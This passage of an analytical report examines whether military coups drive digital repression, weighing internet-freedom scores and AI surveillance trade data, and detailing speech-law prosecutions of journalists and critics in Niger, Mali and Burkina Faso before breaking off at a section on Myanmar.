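Thailand's change was much smaller. The country lost six points in three years and slowly recovered most of them, reaching 35 in Freedom House's *Thailand* (2019) and 39 in its *Thailand* (2022). The theory can explain the slow recovery, because after 2019 any new law had to get past senators whom the junta had chosen. It does not explain Kenya as easily, which lost six points in one year while its parliament and courts kept working, according to Freedom House's *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies* (2025).

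The timing of Egypt's decline on the same index also fits the theory poorly. Its score went only from 40 in the 2013 edition to 39 in 2015, the first two years after the 2013 coup, when no parliament sat. It then fell to 28 by 2018, after a parliament loyal to President Sisi was seated. The theory still holds in a narrow sense, because the president could already get what he wanted from that parliament, but this makes filling a legislature with supporters look much the same as closing it.

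### What the scores can bear

These scores partly measure the independence of courts and regulators. One of the 21 questions, worth up to six points, covers whether the law protects online rights and whether the courts that enforce it are independent. Another, worth up to four, covers the independence of regulators. A junta that dismisses judges and takes over the regulator therefore lowers its country's score by definition, even if it never blocks a web page. Some other points have little to do with repression. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House's *Thailand* added a point because more people were online. By contrast, it deducted a point because leaked documents indicated that security forces had hacked civil society groups.

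The scale also reflects change poorly near the bottom. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025) judges that the junta's new filtering equipment moved the country from basic to advanced digital repression in 2025, but the score stayed at 9. The rights group worked with Freedom House on that year's country report, and some of the experts on other countries remain anonymous for their own safety, as Vesteinsson, Baker and colleagues acknowledge in *Freedom on the Net*. People in these positions often know the country best, but they are unlikely to start with a neutral view of the junta. Freedom House does not score internet freedom in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger or Gabon, so the before-and-after evidence comes from very few countries.

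A larger problem is that coups happen in countries already in trouble. In 2021 the steepest falls in internet freedom after Myanmar's were in Belarus and Uganda, which had electoral crises but no coup, according to Shahbaz and Funk's *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* (2021). In Freedom House's broader index, *Freedom in the World 2026*, the largest declines of 2025 were in Guinea-Bissau, Tanzania, Burkina Faso, Madagascar and El Salvador. Soldiers took power that year in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar, and already held it in Burkina Faso, but Tanzania and El Salvador had civilian governments. Gabon, whose coup leader won a presidential election that April, had one of the largest gains.

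Governments with parliaments have tightened control just as sharply when those parliaments agreed with them. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes a statute Russia adopted in February 2026 that lets the security service shut down networks once the president issues a decree. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president used a decree to give a state company a monopoly on international traffic. Bangladesh's interim government, which took over after an uprising in August 2024, ruled by ordinance without a parliament, yet the country made the index's largest gain two years running. One ordinance reportedly bans shutdowns of telecom networks, though the government had not published the final text. But the interim government also prosecuted journalists it considered too favourable to the old government, so the absence of a parliament did some harm there as well.

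Failed coups would be a better test than any of these cases, because a country where soldiers try and fail to take power has much the same crisis but keeps its parliament and courts. If governments that survive a coup attempt tighten surveillance and speech law about as much as juntas do, losing those institutions cannot be decisive. Turkey's experience suggests that they do. After the failed coup of July 2016, its elected government ruled by emergency decree for two years, and one decree closed 131 media outlets within two weeks of the attempt. But the ruling party controlled parliament, and the government dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors, so the judicial check on it was much weaker even though it had survived the coup.

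Drafting history would also help test this view. If ministry officials had finished a text before the coup and elected deputies had been ready to pass it, issuing it by decree did little more than save the government time. The strongest evidence against the view would be a freely elected parliament, with independent courts and no senate or president blocking repeal, that kept the junta's rules because it found them useful.

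## The case that equipment, money and inherited law matter more

Elected parliaments have often already passed the laws a junta needs to prosecute a Facebook post or read a suspect's messages. Mali's parliament passed a cybercrime law in December 2019, eight months before the first of the country's two recent coups. Niger's parliament passed a cybercrime law the same year and an interception law in 2020, and the officers who seized power in 2023 inherited both. Burkina Faso's parliament amended the penal code in 2019 to punish anyone who demoralises the armed forces.

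People who emphasize equipment, money and inherited law think a coup changes little besides who signs the orders. They argue that a state can watch its citizens only as far as its equipment, credit, electricity and trained staff allow, and that the law tends to follow what the state can already do. The claim that most of the law predates the coup and the claim that resources limit surveillance need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

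Juntas do inherit a large body of law, but elected governments did not write all of it. An assembly appointed by Thai generals after their 2006 coup passed the Computer Crimes Act of 2007, and an earlier junta in Myanmar wrote the country's Electronic Transactions Law in 2004. Elected governments have also sometimes used such powers. From June 2019, Aung San Suu Kyi's government cut mobile internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states under the Telecommunications Law of 2013. By contrast, Niger's elected government abolished prison terms for online defamation in 2022. The dates of the statutes show that juntas need less new law than one might expect, but they give little indication of whether an elected government would have enforced the same laws in the same way.

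### Who buys the tools

Elected governments buy the same equipment. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries for AI-enabled surveillance, in which a trained model recognises or sorts faces, number plates or text. He found it in 75 countries, including 51% of advanced democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the regimes in between.

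The latest version of the index, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, June 2022), covers 179 countries and records AI surveillance tools in 97. Governments in 78 countries had facial recognition in public places, 69 had "smart policing" (software that analyses data to direct officers or predict crime), 64 had smart-city or safe-city platforms, which connect cameras and other sensors to a control centre, and 38 monitored social media. Part of the rise in the total since 2019 may come from adding social media monitoring as a category. Democracies made up 52 of the 97, according to *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022).

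The index records only whether a country has a tool. One city's trial of facial recognition counts the same as a national network, and Feldstein did not try to separate lawful from unlawful use or to link any system to harm. The sources are also uneven, since a company like Huawei has reason to advertise its sales while others keep theirs quiet. The index is therefore evidence that democracies own this equipment, but not that they use it as autocracies do. Feldstein thinks the quality of a country's governance matters most in whether its government abuses the tools.

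Strong democracies' greater wealth explains much of their lead in cross-border AI deals, because rich countries buy more of most things. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. Among the hundred largest economies, strong democracies made 18.2 deals on average and the other countries 8.5. After income and distance were accounted for, autocracies and weak democracies were about four percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy a given advanced good, such as robots or genomic products, from a given country, but almost as likely to buy surveillance AI.

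Among countries of similar income and distance, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American sales did not favor autocracies or weak democracies in this way. These figures do not independently confirm Feldstein's, because the economists started from his bibliography and added to it. They also knew the value of only about 5% of the deals.

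### Unrest and purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) follows the same places within China over time to test whether political unrest makes a government buy surveillance technology, which a comparison between countries cannot show. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats, taken from a global database of news reports for 2014 to 2020, with almost three million government contracts. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security bodies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand.

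Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police software. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture had unrest too. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger.

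The economists used the same weather data to test whether the software worked. In prefectures where the police's stock of facial recognition software was one standard deviation larger, weather that favoured unrest produced about a quarter less of it. Where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold. The economists also could not observe what the police did with the software, so they could not tell whether it reduced unrest through arrests or deterrence.

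This is the best available evidence that such systems help a government control protest, and it fits the supply view well. Chinese police bought more equipment when they felt threatened, and no legislature had to act. But China makes the equipment and its local governments can afford it, and an army that has just taken over Niger is not in that position.

The later paper on exports comes closer to that position. In a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation, an autocracy or weak democracy was seven to ten percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Strong democracies showed no such response, and purchases from the United States did not rise. If governments buy because of unrest, a coup in an unstable year may appear to cause purchases that the instability would have caused anyway.

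Even so, the result provides little direct evidence about coups. The sample covers only the hundred largest economies, so it almost certainly leaves out Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. It would be simple to compare purchases before and after coups with these data, but too few countries in the sample had coups between 2008 and 2021 for the comparison to detect much.

### Credit, electricity and staff

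Poorer governments mostly buy surveillance systems on credit. The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) covers eleven countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, each studied by researchers from that country. The eleven governments have spent at least 2 billion dollars on Chinese camera networks and control centres, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria, which has an elected government, is the largest buyer. It has spent more than 470 million dollars on systems that recognise faces and number plates, as Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports, and soft loans typically pay for such packages.

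Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries, writes the journalist Jevans Nyabiage. Chinese lending helps to explain this. State banks such as the China Development Bank require borrowers to use Chinese suppliers, according to *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Feldstein's 2019 study found that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not otherwise have got the technology.

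Money is a weaker explanation for why governments want the cameras. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Direct financing came closest to predicting imports, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. In a literature review, *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* (2022), Hicks found no reports of the Chinese state pressing governments to buy, and a few accounts of officials saying they had felt no pressure. Sellers present the systems as a way to cut crime, but Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the eleven-country study, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) that governments use them to watch their critics.

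European governments have paid for surveillance too. Privacy International, a London campaign group, reported in 2020 that an EU fund for Africa had set aside 11.5 million euros for surveillance in Niger, including drones, cameras and a wiretapping centre. Niger had an elected president at the time. Within days of the 2023 coup, the EU suspended security cooperation and Nigeria cut off its electricity exports, which had met most of Niger's demand. The officers could now make any rule by decree, but they had lost some of the money and electricity they would need to enforce it.

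Buying a system does not guarantee that it works. Feldstein describes in his 2022 essay how Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. A Kenyan smart-city project had barely started after thirteen years of legal and logistical trouble. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese systems mostly "security theater", meant to intimidate. He blames a lack of capacity and expertise, and incompatible equipment. He also cites the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent".

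Trained staff matter because these systems produce many false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls the underlying problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Suppose a city of a million adults has 100 protest organisers, and software flags 95 of them along with 1% of everyone else. Police then have about 10,000 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an organiser. If they raise the threshold to flag only 0.1% of everyone else, the list shrinks to roughly 1,000 names but might include only 60 organisers. Someone has to check the names either way. In China, police forces that had bought facial recognition hired fewer new officers a year later and put a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs. A police force short of literate, trained officers cannot easily do the same.

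Weak control of territory also limits state surveillance. Jihadists in Mali and Burkina Faso have destroyed phone masts, leaving no calls to intercept in areas without a network. Studies of cameras in capital cities do not capture this limit.

Myanmar offers some support for the idea that law follows equipment. The junta circulated drafts of a cybersecurity law in 2021 and 2022, the second of which would have punished unauthorised use of VPNs. It began blocking VPNs on a large scale in mid-2024, with filtering equipment from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, and enacted the law only in January 2025. The generals therefore wanted the rule long before they could enforce it, and the timing suggests that getting the equipment determined only when they legislated.

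### The same cameras under different rules

Defenders of the institutional view reply that equipment bought under one set of rules can be used quite differently once those rules are gone. Myanmar is again the clearest case. In December 2020 the elected government launched a safe-city system in the capital, Naypyidaw, with 335 Huawei cameras that could recognise faces and number plates and alert officials to people on a wanted list. At the time, a 2017 privacy law barred officials from searching homes or intercepting communications without legal authority. The army took power seven weeks after the launch, gaining control of the cameras and the wanted list, and in mid-February 2021 it suspended the privacy law's protections.

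This case is inconclusive. The elected government had installed the cameras without any law on biometric data, so the coup removed protections that were already thin. The number of arrests the cameras led to is also much harder to establish than their presence.

Broader comparisons also support this case. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a cross-national study, finds that democracies have more capacity for digital repression than closed regimes but generally refrain from using it, except under illiberal leaders. In the trade data, election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but not in strong democracies that did the same. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that a government's effort to tighten control led to both the imports and the decline than that the imports caused the decline. They found a similar though less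 certain pattern with American equipment.

Hicks reports that almost every study she consulted names quality of governance as the main reason some governments use the tools for repression. She cautions that this conclusion rests on earlier judgements that researchers are still examining. Some of the agreement may therefore come from authors citing one another.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over how much law is new after a coup. Counting decrees will not settle this, because a long new code may largely repeat the old one, while Niger's 2024 ordinance restoring prison for online defamation changed little text but exposed many more people to jail. It is more useful to compare what officials could lawfully do, and what people could lawfully say, on the day before the coup and a few years later. If little changed, inherited law explains more than the coup does. If much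 changed, it matters whether the changes concern the war, as the governments' security case implies, or also protect ministers from criticism.

It is also unclear whether decrees bring in equipment or only permit its use. Contract dates would help show which. Systems that a junta could order only because of its decree would support the institutional view, while cameras and interception centres already in place before the coup would support the inheritance view. Purchases that follow unrest or a new loan, whoever is in power, would support the supply view. Vendors and armies often keep such contracts secret, so a missing contract proves little. Feldstein (2026), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, may offer another test, because he scores repression and the capacity for it separately for 2004 to 2024. If a coup removes restraints, the repression score should rise well before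 the capacity score changes.

The three views lead to different predictions about whether the rules outlast the rulers. If governments adopted the rules because of a war, they should drop them when the war ends. If the rules depend on the absence of a parliament and independent courts, they should disappear once an elected majority has the power to repeal them. If every government finds them useful, they will survive even then.

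The last dispute is over what limits surveillance under a coup government. If courts and legislatures are the main restraint, a junta that has closed them can watch people as closely as it wants, and the severity of its decrees will be a fair guide to how closely it does. If the limits are money, electricity, staff and territory, a poor junta can issue harsh decrees and still monitor very little beyond the capital. It can still jail someone for a post that an informer has shown to the police, which takes no AI and hardly any electricity. Enforcement of speech offences may therefore change much faster after a coup than camera networks do.

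## Speech offences in Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso before and after the coups

On 25 July 2023, the day before Niger's coup, a Nigerien who insulted a minister on Facebook risked a fine of up to 10 million CFA francs, about 16,000 dollars. A year later the same post could bring one to three years in prison and a fine of up to 5 million francs, because the junta had restored a penalty that an elected parliament introduced in 2019. In the autumn of 2025, prosecutors charged six Nigerien journalists with a different offence, which had carried a prison term both before and after the coup.

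The juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso also inherited most of the speech offences they enforce. In all three countries, the officers' additions mostly concern who brings the case and what can happen to the accused. The accused can now lose their nationality in Niger. In Burkina Faso they can be forced into military service and, since 2026, sentenced to death for terrorism.

### Niger's speech law since 2010

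| Date | Who made the rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | An earlier junta, by ordinance | Ended prison terms for press offences |
| July 2019 | Elected parliament | Cybercrime law set prison terms for online defamation and insult, and for data "likely to disturb public order" |
| July 2022 | Bazoum's elected government | Replaced prison with fines for defamation and insult, but kept six months to three years for the public-order offence |
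| 7 June 2024 | General Tiani, by ordinance | Set one to three years for defamation or insult, and two to five years for data likely to disturb public order, even if true |
| 27 August 2024 | Junta, by ordinance | Created a terrorism database; people on it can lose their nationality |
| 26 December 2025 | Cabinet, by draft ordinance | Forbade sharing information that could hinder a general mobilisation |
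| March and June 2026 | Junta | Capped pretrial detention in terrorism cases at 12 months, then raised the cap to four years, each renewable once |

The junta that overthrew President Mamadou Tandja of Niger in February 2010 wrote the most liberal of these rules. It held power for little more than a year, and in that time it abolished prison for press offences. The 2019 cybercrime law let the authorities get around that protection, because it also covered what journalists published online. In 2020, under an elected president, the authorities were already using it to arrest and prosecute journalists, activists and social media users, according to Closing Spaces' *Niger reinstates prison sentences under amended cybercrime law*. Parliament passed the interception law the same year. The campaign group AfricTivistes asked President Mahamadou Issoufou to send it back to parliament for a second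 vote, as The Point's *Adoption of the law intercepting certain communications sent electronically in Niger* reports, but he signed it. Bazoum's government later brought the penalties for defamation and insult back into line with the 2010 ordinance.

Tiani's ordinance of June 2024 undid Bazoum's reform and raised the penalties for an offence that Bazoum had left alone. Spreading data "likely to disturb public order or undermine human dignity" had carried six months to three years in prison. It now carries two to five years, even if the information is true, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, which reviewed a copy of the text. The 2019 wording that Closing Spaces quotes did not mention falsity either, so the ordinance may only have spelled out what prosecutors could already argue. Article 31 also sets a fine of two to five million CFA francs for the offence, the Media Foundation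 for West Africa reports.

In Niger, enforcement changed before the law did. Amnesty International's *Niger. « Menacés et mis au pas »* (2025), which draws on 36 interviews, describes the cases of two women activists in 2023. One was the blogger Samira Sabou, who was held for eight days in an unknown location. Both women reappeared in police or gendarmerie custody, where they were questioned about their social media comments on the new authorities. Prosecutors charged them under the cybercrime law, which was unchanged since Bazoum's presidency. In April 2024, two months before the ordinance, the authorities arrested Idrissa Soumana Maïga, editor of the newspaper *L'Enquêteur*, and Ousmane Toudou, a journalist who had advised Bazoum. Maïga faced five to ten years for undermining national defence and Toudou faced treason charges, both before a military court and neither under the cybercrime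 law.

Five days after Tiani signed the ordinance, the justice minister said he had told prosecutors to pursue offenders "without weakness or complacency". According to Reporters Without Borders, nearly ten journalists had suffered the consequences by November 2025. Courts also imprisoned or fined several journalists from 2019 to 2022, but there is no comparable count for those years, so these figures cannot show how much prosecutions rose.

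The best-known of these cases concerns journalists who shared an invitation to a government news conference. Prosecutors charged six of them with complicity in distributing documents likely to disturb public order. In November 2025 a court released Moussa Kaka, Abdoul Aziz Idé and Souleymane Brah on bail and sent the other three to a prison outside Niamey. Youssouf Seriba and Oumarou Kané left prison on 15 July 2026, while Ibro Chaibou was still there later that month, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Seriba and Kané spent more than eight months in custody without a verdict, longer than the minimum sentence under the old law. Prosecutors could have brought the same charge before the coup, but the junta had since raised the likely sentence, and the defendants had fewer places to take a complaint.

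### Niger's terrorism database and mobilisation rules

Niger made the largest change to the text of its speech law in an ordinance of 27 August 2024, which is separate from the cybercrime law. The ordinance creates a database of people, groups and organisations involved in terrorism, or in any other offence that harms the nation's strategic interests or seriously disturbs public peace. In Amnesty International's reading, the offences listed in Article 3 could include communicating with a country that the authorities consider an enemy, taking part in an effort to demoralise the army or the nation, exposing Nigeriens to reprisals through acts the government did not approve, and simply sharing information on social networks.

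Being on the list can freeze a person's assets and restrict their movements. Under Article 9, the government can provisionally withdraw the nationality of someone accused of harming the state's strategic interests or public peace, either during the preliminary investigation or at the request of the intelligence services. Anyone then sentenced to five years or more on such charges loses it outright. The maximum sentence for spreading data likely to disturb public order is also five years, so in theory a person could lose their nationality over a Facebook post.

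Niger's government has so far used its power to withdraw nationality mainly against its political and armed opponents. Amnesty International counted 21 people who had provisionally lost their nationality by January 2025, including former members of Bazoum's government, exiled officials who had served under him, and leaders of armed groups. Human Rights Watch counted at least 18 exiled opposition figures by July 2026. The lower number does not mean that anyone regained their nationality, because Amnesty's total included the armed group leaders. In June 2026 the authorities also withdrew the citizenship of Mariama Djibrine, who heads a coalition of opposition groups from the Nigerien, Malian and Burkinabe diasporas.

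Most states keep a terrorism list, and Niger has good reason to want one because it is fighting affiliates of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. But Niger's list covers a wider range of offences than most and gives listed people fewer ways to challenge their listing. They can appeal only to a commission whose members the junta's leader appoints. The ordinance does not require written notice or provide for an appeal to a court. It also does not rule out making people stateless, although Niger joined the 1961 convention on statelessness without reserving a right to do so. In France, whose public law Niger's lawyers know well, the government can strip nationality for terrorism only after a conviction and with the agreement of the Council of State, and only from people who acquired French nationality after birth and hold another.

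The legal force of the December 2025 mobilisation text is less clear. Human Rights Watch treats it as a law that already gives the authorities new powers. The Media Foundation for West Africa, following the official communiqué, describes it as a draft ordinance adopted by the cabinet, which would not be binding until the president signed it. Both accounts include limits on sharing information and a duty to report nationals of "hostile" countries and acts that could obstruct mobilisation.

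The ban on sharing adds fairly little, since the public-order offence already covers true information that might cause trouble. The duty to report is a bigger step because it obliges people to inform on others, whereas the earlier rules punished them for their own speech. Human Rights Watch objects that such vague terms could be used against critics, and points out that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does not allow states to suspend its rights even in an emergency.

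Niger's rule on pretrial detention shows most clearly how quickly a government can change the law without a parliament. Moussa Tchangari, who runs the civic group Alternatives Espaces Citoyens and has long criticised governments, has been in custody since December 2024 on charges that include glorifying terrorism. In March 2026 the junta adopted a code of criminal procedure that capped pretrial detention in terrorism cases at 12 months, renewable once. On 19 June his lawyers applied for his release. The court of appeal had three days to rule but did not. A week later the authorities raised the cap to four years, renewable once, which allows up to eight years without a trial. His lawyers argue that the new limit cannot apply retroactively. The government may also have had other detainees in mind, but an elected parliament would have found it hard to change the rule within a week, and even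 harder to do so without public notice.

Some of the junta's measures need no new rule. In June 2026 the foreign minister told Niger's embassies to monitor online criticism of the military authorities. The instruction creates no offence, but the monitoring can supply names for the database.

### Mali: an old law and a new court

Mali's military rulers have had little need to rewrite the cybercrime law they inherited, but they have changed how the state uses it. In 2022 they set up a national cybercrime unit in Bamako, with its own prosecutors and court, and empowered it to apply eight legal texts to online offences, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026).

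Mali also has a press law, passed in 2000, that sets lighter sentences for journalists, so which law applies can decide whether a journalist goes to prison for years. Article 54 of the 2019 cybercrime law allows ordinary criminal penalties except for offences committed by the "press on the Internet", a phrase it does not define. In June 2026 the unit's first deputy prosecutor, Mohamed Timbiné, said that the press law applies if someone defames a person in a newspaper and the article stays on paper. If the article then appears on social networks and has consequences there, he said, the cybercrime law applies, even to a journalist. Since any reader can photograph a page and post it, journalists can face the cybercrime law without posting anything themselves, which leaves the press law with very little to cover.

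Youssouf Sissoko, who edits the weekly *L'Alternance*, was the first of three journalists affected in 2026. Police arrested him in February after he published an article criticising General Tiani, the ruler of neighbouring Niger and an ally of Mali's junta. On 23 March the cybercrime court sentenced him to two years in prison and a fine of one million CFA francs for undermining the credibility of the state. *Appel du journaliste Youssouf Sissoko suite à sa condamnation* (Konté, 2026) reports that the Bamako court of appeal set his appeal for 5 October.

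Chahana Takiou, editor of the newspaper *Le 22 Septembre*, went to prison for objecting to that case. At a media forum in Bamako in early June, he told a prosecutor on the same panel that Sissoko should have been tried under the press law, and that judges had been "superbly ignoring" that law. Police arrested him on 8 June. The charge was undermining the credibility of the state through the judicial system. His lawyers asked for his release because he has diabetes and heart problems, but the prosecutor refused, according to allAfrica. On 3 August the court sentenced him to twelve months, six of them suspended, as the prosecutor had requested (allAfrica, *West Africa*, 2026). Counting from his arrest, he would finish the other six in early December 2026.

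Abdrahamane Keïta, director of the weekly *Le Témoin*, received the longest term of the three. On 4 June he said on a television talk show that Kidal, in the north, was under the control of Iyad Ag Ghali, the leader of JNIM. Five days later the cybercrime unit summoned and detained him. On 14 September the court sentenced him to three years in prison, one of them suspended, for a regionalist offence that undermined national unity and for publishing false information, and ordered him to pay the state one million CFA francs, allAfrica reports. The prison term again matched the prosecutor's request.

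The false-information charge is the weak point of the case. The jihadist group JNIM and the separatist FLA had taken Kidal from the army and its Russian allies in April, so Keïta was right that the state had lost the town. He left out the FLA, and officials may have thought it harmful to credit the jihadists alone, but the court treated what would be a dispute about emphasis as a crime.

Between March and September 2026, Malian courts sentenced at least seven people to prison for things they had said or written, with between six months and 20 years to serve. Alpha Yaya Sangaré, a former gendarme, received the 20-year term for a book about terrorism and the state's handling of it. The criminal chamber of the cybercrime court convicted him of treason, undermining the credit of the state and spreading false news likely to shake military discipline, according to L'Essor's *Cybercriminalité* (2026).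 The prosecutor had asked for the death penalty. His trial there over a book suggests that the cybercrime court has become a general court for speech offences.

In Mali, a second prosecution kept the radio host Mohamed Youssouf Bathily, known as Ras Bath, and the activist Rokia Doumbia in detention after their first cases had ended. Police arrested both on 13 March 2023, in separate incidents. Bathily had said that a former prime minister who died in detention had been "murdered", and Doumbia had posted a video about living costs, power cuts and the transition's leaders. Sixteen days later prosecutors opened the second case, over comments the two had made on his programme about rising prices. Doumbia was eventually acquitted on appeal in her first case, and Bathily served his sentence in his. On 17 August 2026 the Bamako court of appeal sentenced each of them to ten years in prison, three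 of them suspended, for criminal conspiracy and undermining the credibility of the state through communication technologies, according to allAfrica. Their lawyers said they would go to the Supreme Court.

The law has also been used against an activist whom allAfrica describes as pro-junta, Adama Diarra, known as Ben le Cerveau. On the day of Takiou's sentence, the appeal court's criminal chamber sentenced Diarra to five years, one of them suspended. A citizens' collective had complained in February 2024 about an audio message full of insults and threats against the transition authorities. Diarra admitted that one of the voices was his and apologised. Aujourd'hui's *Inculpé pour injures et menaces* (2026) reports that the charges rested on articles 20 and 21 of the 2019 law. Threats are a crime almost everywhere, so his case is more ordinary than the journalists', but four years to serve is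 a long sentence for an audio message.

Mali's junta inherited the law's vague exception for the press from an elected parliament, which supports the argument that inherited law matters more than the coup. The rest of the evidence from Mali is weaker. The law was only eight months old when the soldiers took over, so it is hard to say how an elected government would have used it. The junta's appointed assembly also passed a new penal code in late 2024, so some charges in the 2026 trials may rest on newer text. Specialised cybercrime units are not unique to juntas, and Côte d'Ivoire's police have had one for more than a decade. But Timbiné's reading of the law was a choice, and so were the prosecutions. A sufficiently independent court could have limited the phrase "press on the Internet" in the journalists' favour and sent Sissoko's case back to the press law without any change to either statute.

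### Burkina Faso: conscription, harassment and terrorism charges

Burkina Faso's rulers have used cyber law much less. The offence of demoralising the armed forces was already in the penal code when they took power, and their most distinctive way of punishing critics is to conscript them into the army.

Burkina Faso's government has called up critics under a general mobilisation decree that Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in September 2022, issued in April 2023. The decree lets the authorities call up adults and requisition goods and services for the war, but contains no speech offence. In November 2023 at least a dozen journalists, activists and opposition members were told to report for service, and most of them had publicly criticised the government. In December a court in Ouagadougou ruled that it was unlawful to call up the journalist Issaka Lingani and two members of the civic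 movement Balai Citoyen, Rasmané Zinaba and Bassirou Badjo. In February 2024 unidentified men seized Zinaba and Badjo anyway.

The practice continued that August with the call-up of the seven magistrates. In March 2025 security agents took away Guézouma Sanogo and Boukari Ouoba, the leaders of the national journalists' association, days after they had criticised restrictions on the press. A video soon showed them in military uniform. They returned home that July.

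Human Rights Watch calls the conscription of critics in Burkina Faso unlawful. The government can argue that every country at war conscripts and that journalists have no right to an exemption, but the pattern of who receives the orders is the main reason to doubt that defence. Someone looking only for new speech laws after the coup would miss these orders, although they have probably frightened Burkinabe journalists more than a cybercrime statute would have.

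Online harassment also needs no decree. In July 2026 Reporters Without Borders published an investigation of the BIR-C, the network of online activists whom the communication minister praised the following month. According to RFI, the investigators believe that Traoré created the group as soon as he took power. They say its members include activists, people close to the government, one serving minister, whom they do not name, and many anonymous accounts. Members insult and threaten people who criticise Traoré, circulate doctored or defamatory images of them, and mount what the investigators call online raids, mostly against journalists. The group presents itself as a spontaneous citizens' movement, but Reporters Without Borders says the authorities are directly involved. Traoré does have enthusiastic supporters, and many of the anonymous accounts could well belong to ordinary people among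 them, but the authorities could still be directing the group.

Conscription and harassment work poorly against people who have left the country. On 13 November 2026 the attorney general of the Ouagadougou court of appeal, Désiré Sawadogo, announced terrorism cases against critics, many of them abroad. The authorities had issued 14 arrest warrants with extradition requests and seven without, according to Africanews' *Burkina Faso issues arrest warrants for around 20 people, including journalists* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso Targets Critics in Exile* (2026) reports six proceedings against at least 45 people and organisations, all of whom had denounced serious abuses by the army during its operations. They include Lingani, who had won his case against conscription three years earlier, the RFI journalist Newton Ahmed Barry, the former foreign ministers Alpha Barry and Djibril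 Bassolé, and Wassim Nasr, a France 24 journalist who covers jihadist groups.

The charges include complicity in terrorism, financing it and glorifying it, but also ordinary speech offences such as defamation, contempt of public authority and undermining the morale of the armed forces. The prosecutor has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot rule out that some of the accused financed or helped an armed group. But a prosecutor with good evidence of terrorist financing hardly needs to add a defamation charge. *Liberté de la presse au Burkina Faso* (Bassene, 2026) reports that the Committee to Protect Journalists demanded that the authorities drop the cases against journalists.

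In Burkina Faso too, the offences predate the junta, but the junta has made the possible punishments harsher. Elected deputies created the special terrorism court in 2017, and Human Rights Watch has criticised it for long pretrial detention and unfair trials. Elected deputies also removed the death penalty from the penal code in 2018, but the junta restored it in 2026 for terrorism, high treason and espionage. Under the usual rule against retroactive punishment, a court could not impose it for articles or posts published before then, but an exile deciding whether to keep writing would have to trust the court to follow that rule.

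The restored death penalty may also make the warrants harder to carry out. Burkina Faso sent its extradition requests to Côte d'Ivoire, France and the United States. French law forbids extradition for political offences. It also forbids extradition to face a death sentence unless the requesting state gives adequate assurances that it will not carry the sentence out. Côte d'Ivoire's constitution abolished the death penalty, and many of the exiles live there, but the country shares a long border with Burkina Faso and has reasons to avoid a quarrel. Burkina Faso has also asked Ivorian prosecutors to act against Camille Makosso, an Ivorian influencer with about four million followers who regularly attacks the Sahel's juntas.

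Sawadogo said his government had asked the United States to involve Meta in identifying and prosecuting the people who run Facebook pages accused of promoting terrorism. The government can conscript an editor in Ouagadougou with a written order, but it may have to rely on an American company to identify who runs an anonymous Facebook page, and that company has no obligation to answer a Burkinabe court.

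## Telecom and data rules in Myanmar from 2013 to 2026

Myanmar's generals changed far more digital law than the juntas of the Sahel. After the February 2021 coup, they suspended the main privacy safeguards, added speech offences to older laws, and wrote a cybersecurity law covering internet platforms and VPN providers. They legislated through the State Administration Council (SAC) until July 2025, when the National Defence and Security Council (NDSC) took over. The 2008 constitution lets the NDSC hold all state power until a new parliament meets. Min Aung Hlaing signed the laws of both bodies. Some of the early changes were temporary, but the NDSC made the most important one largely permanent in its last weeks.

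### The laws the army inherited

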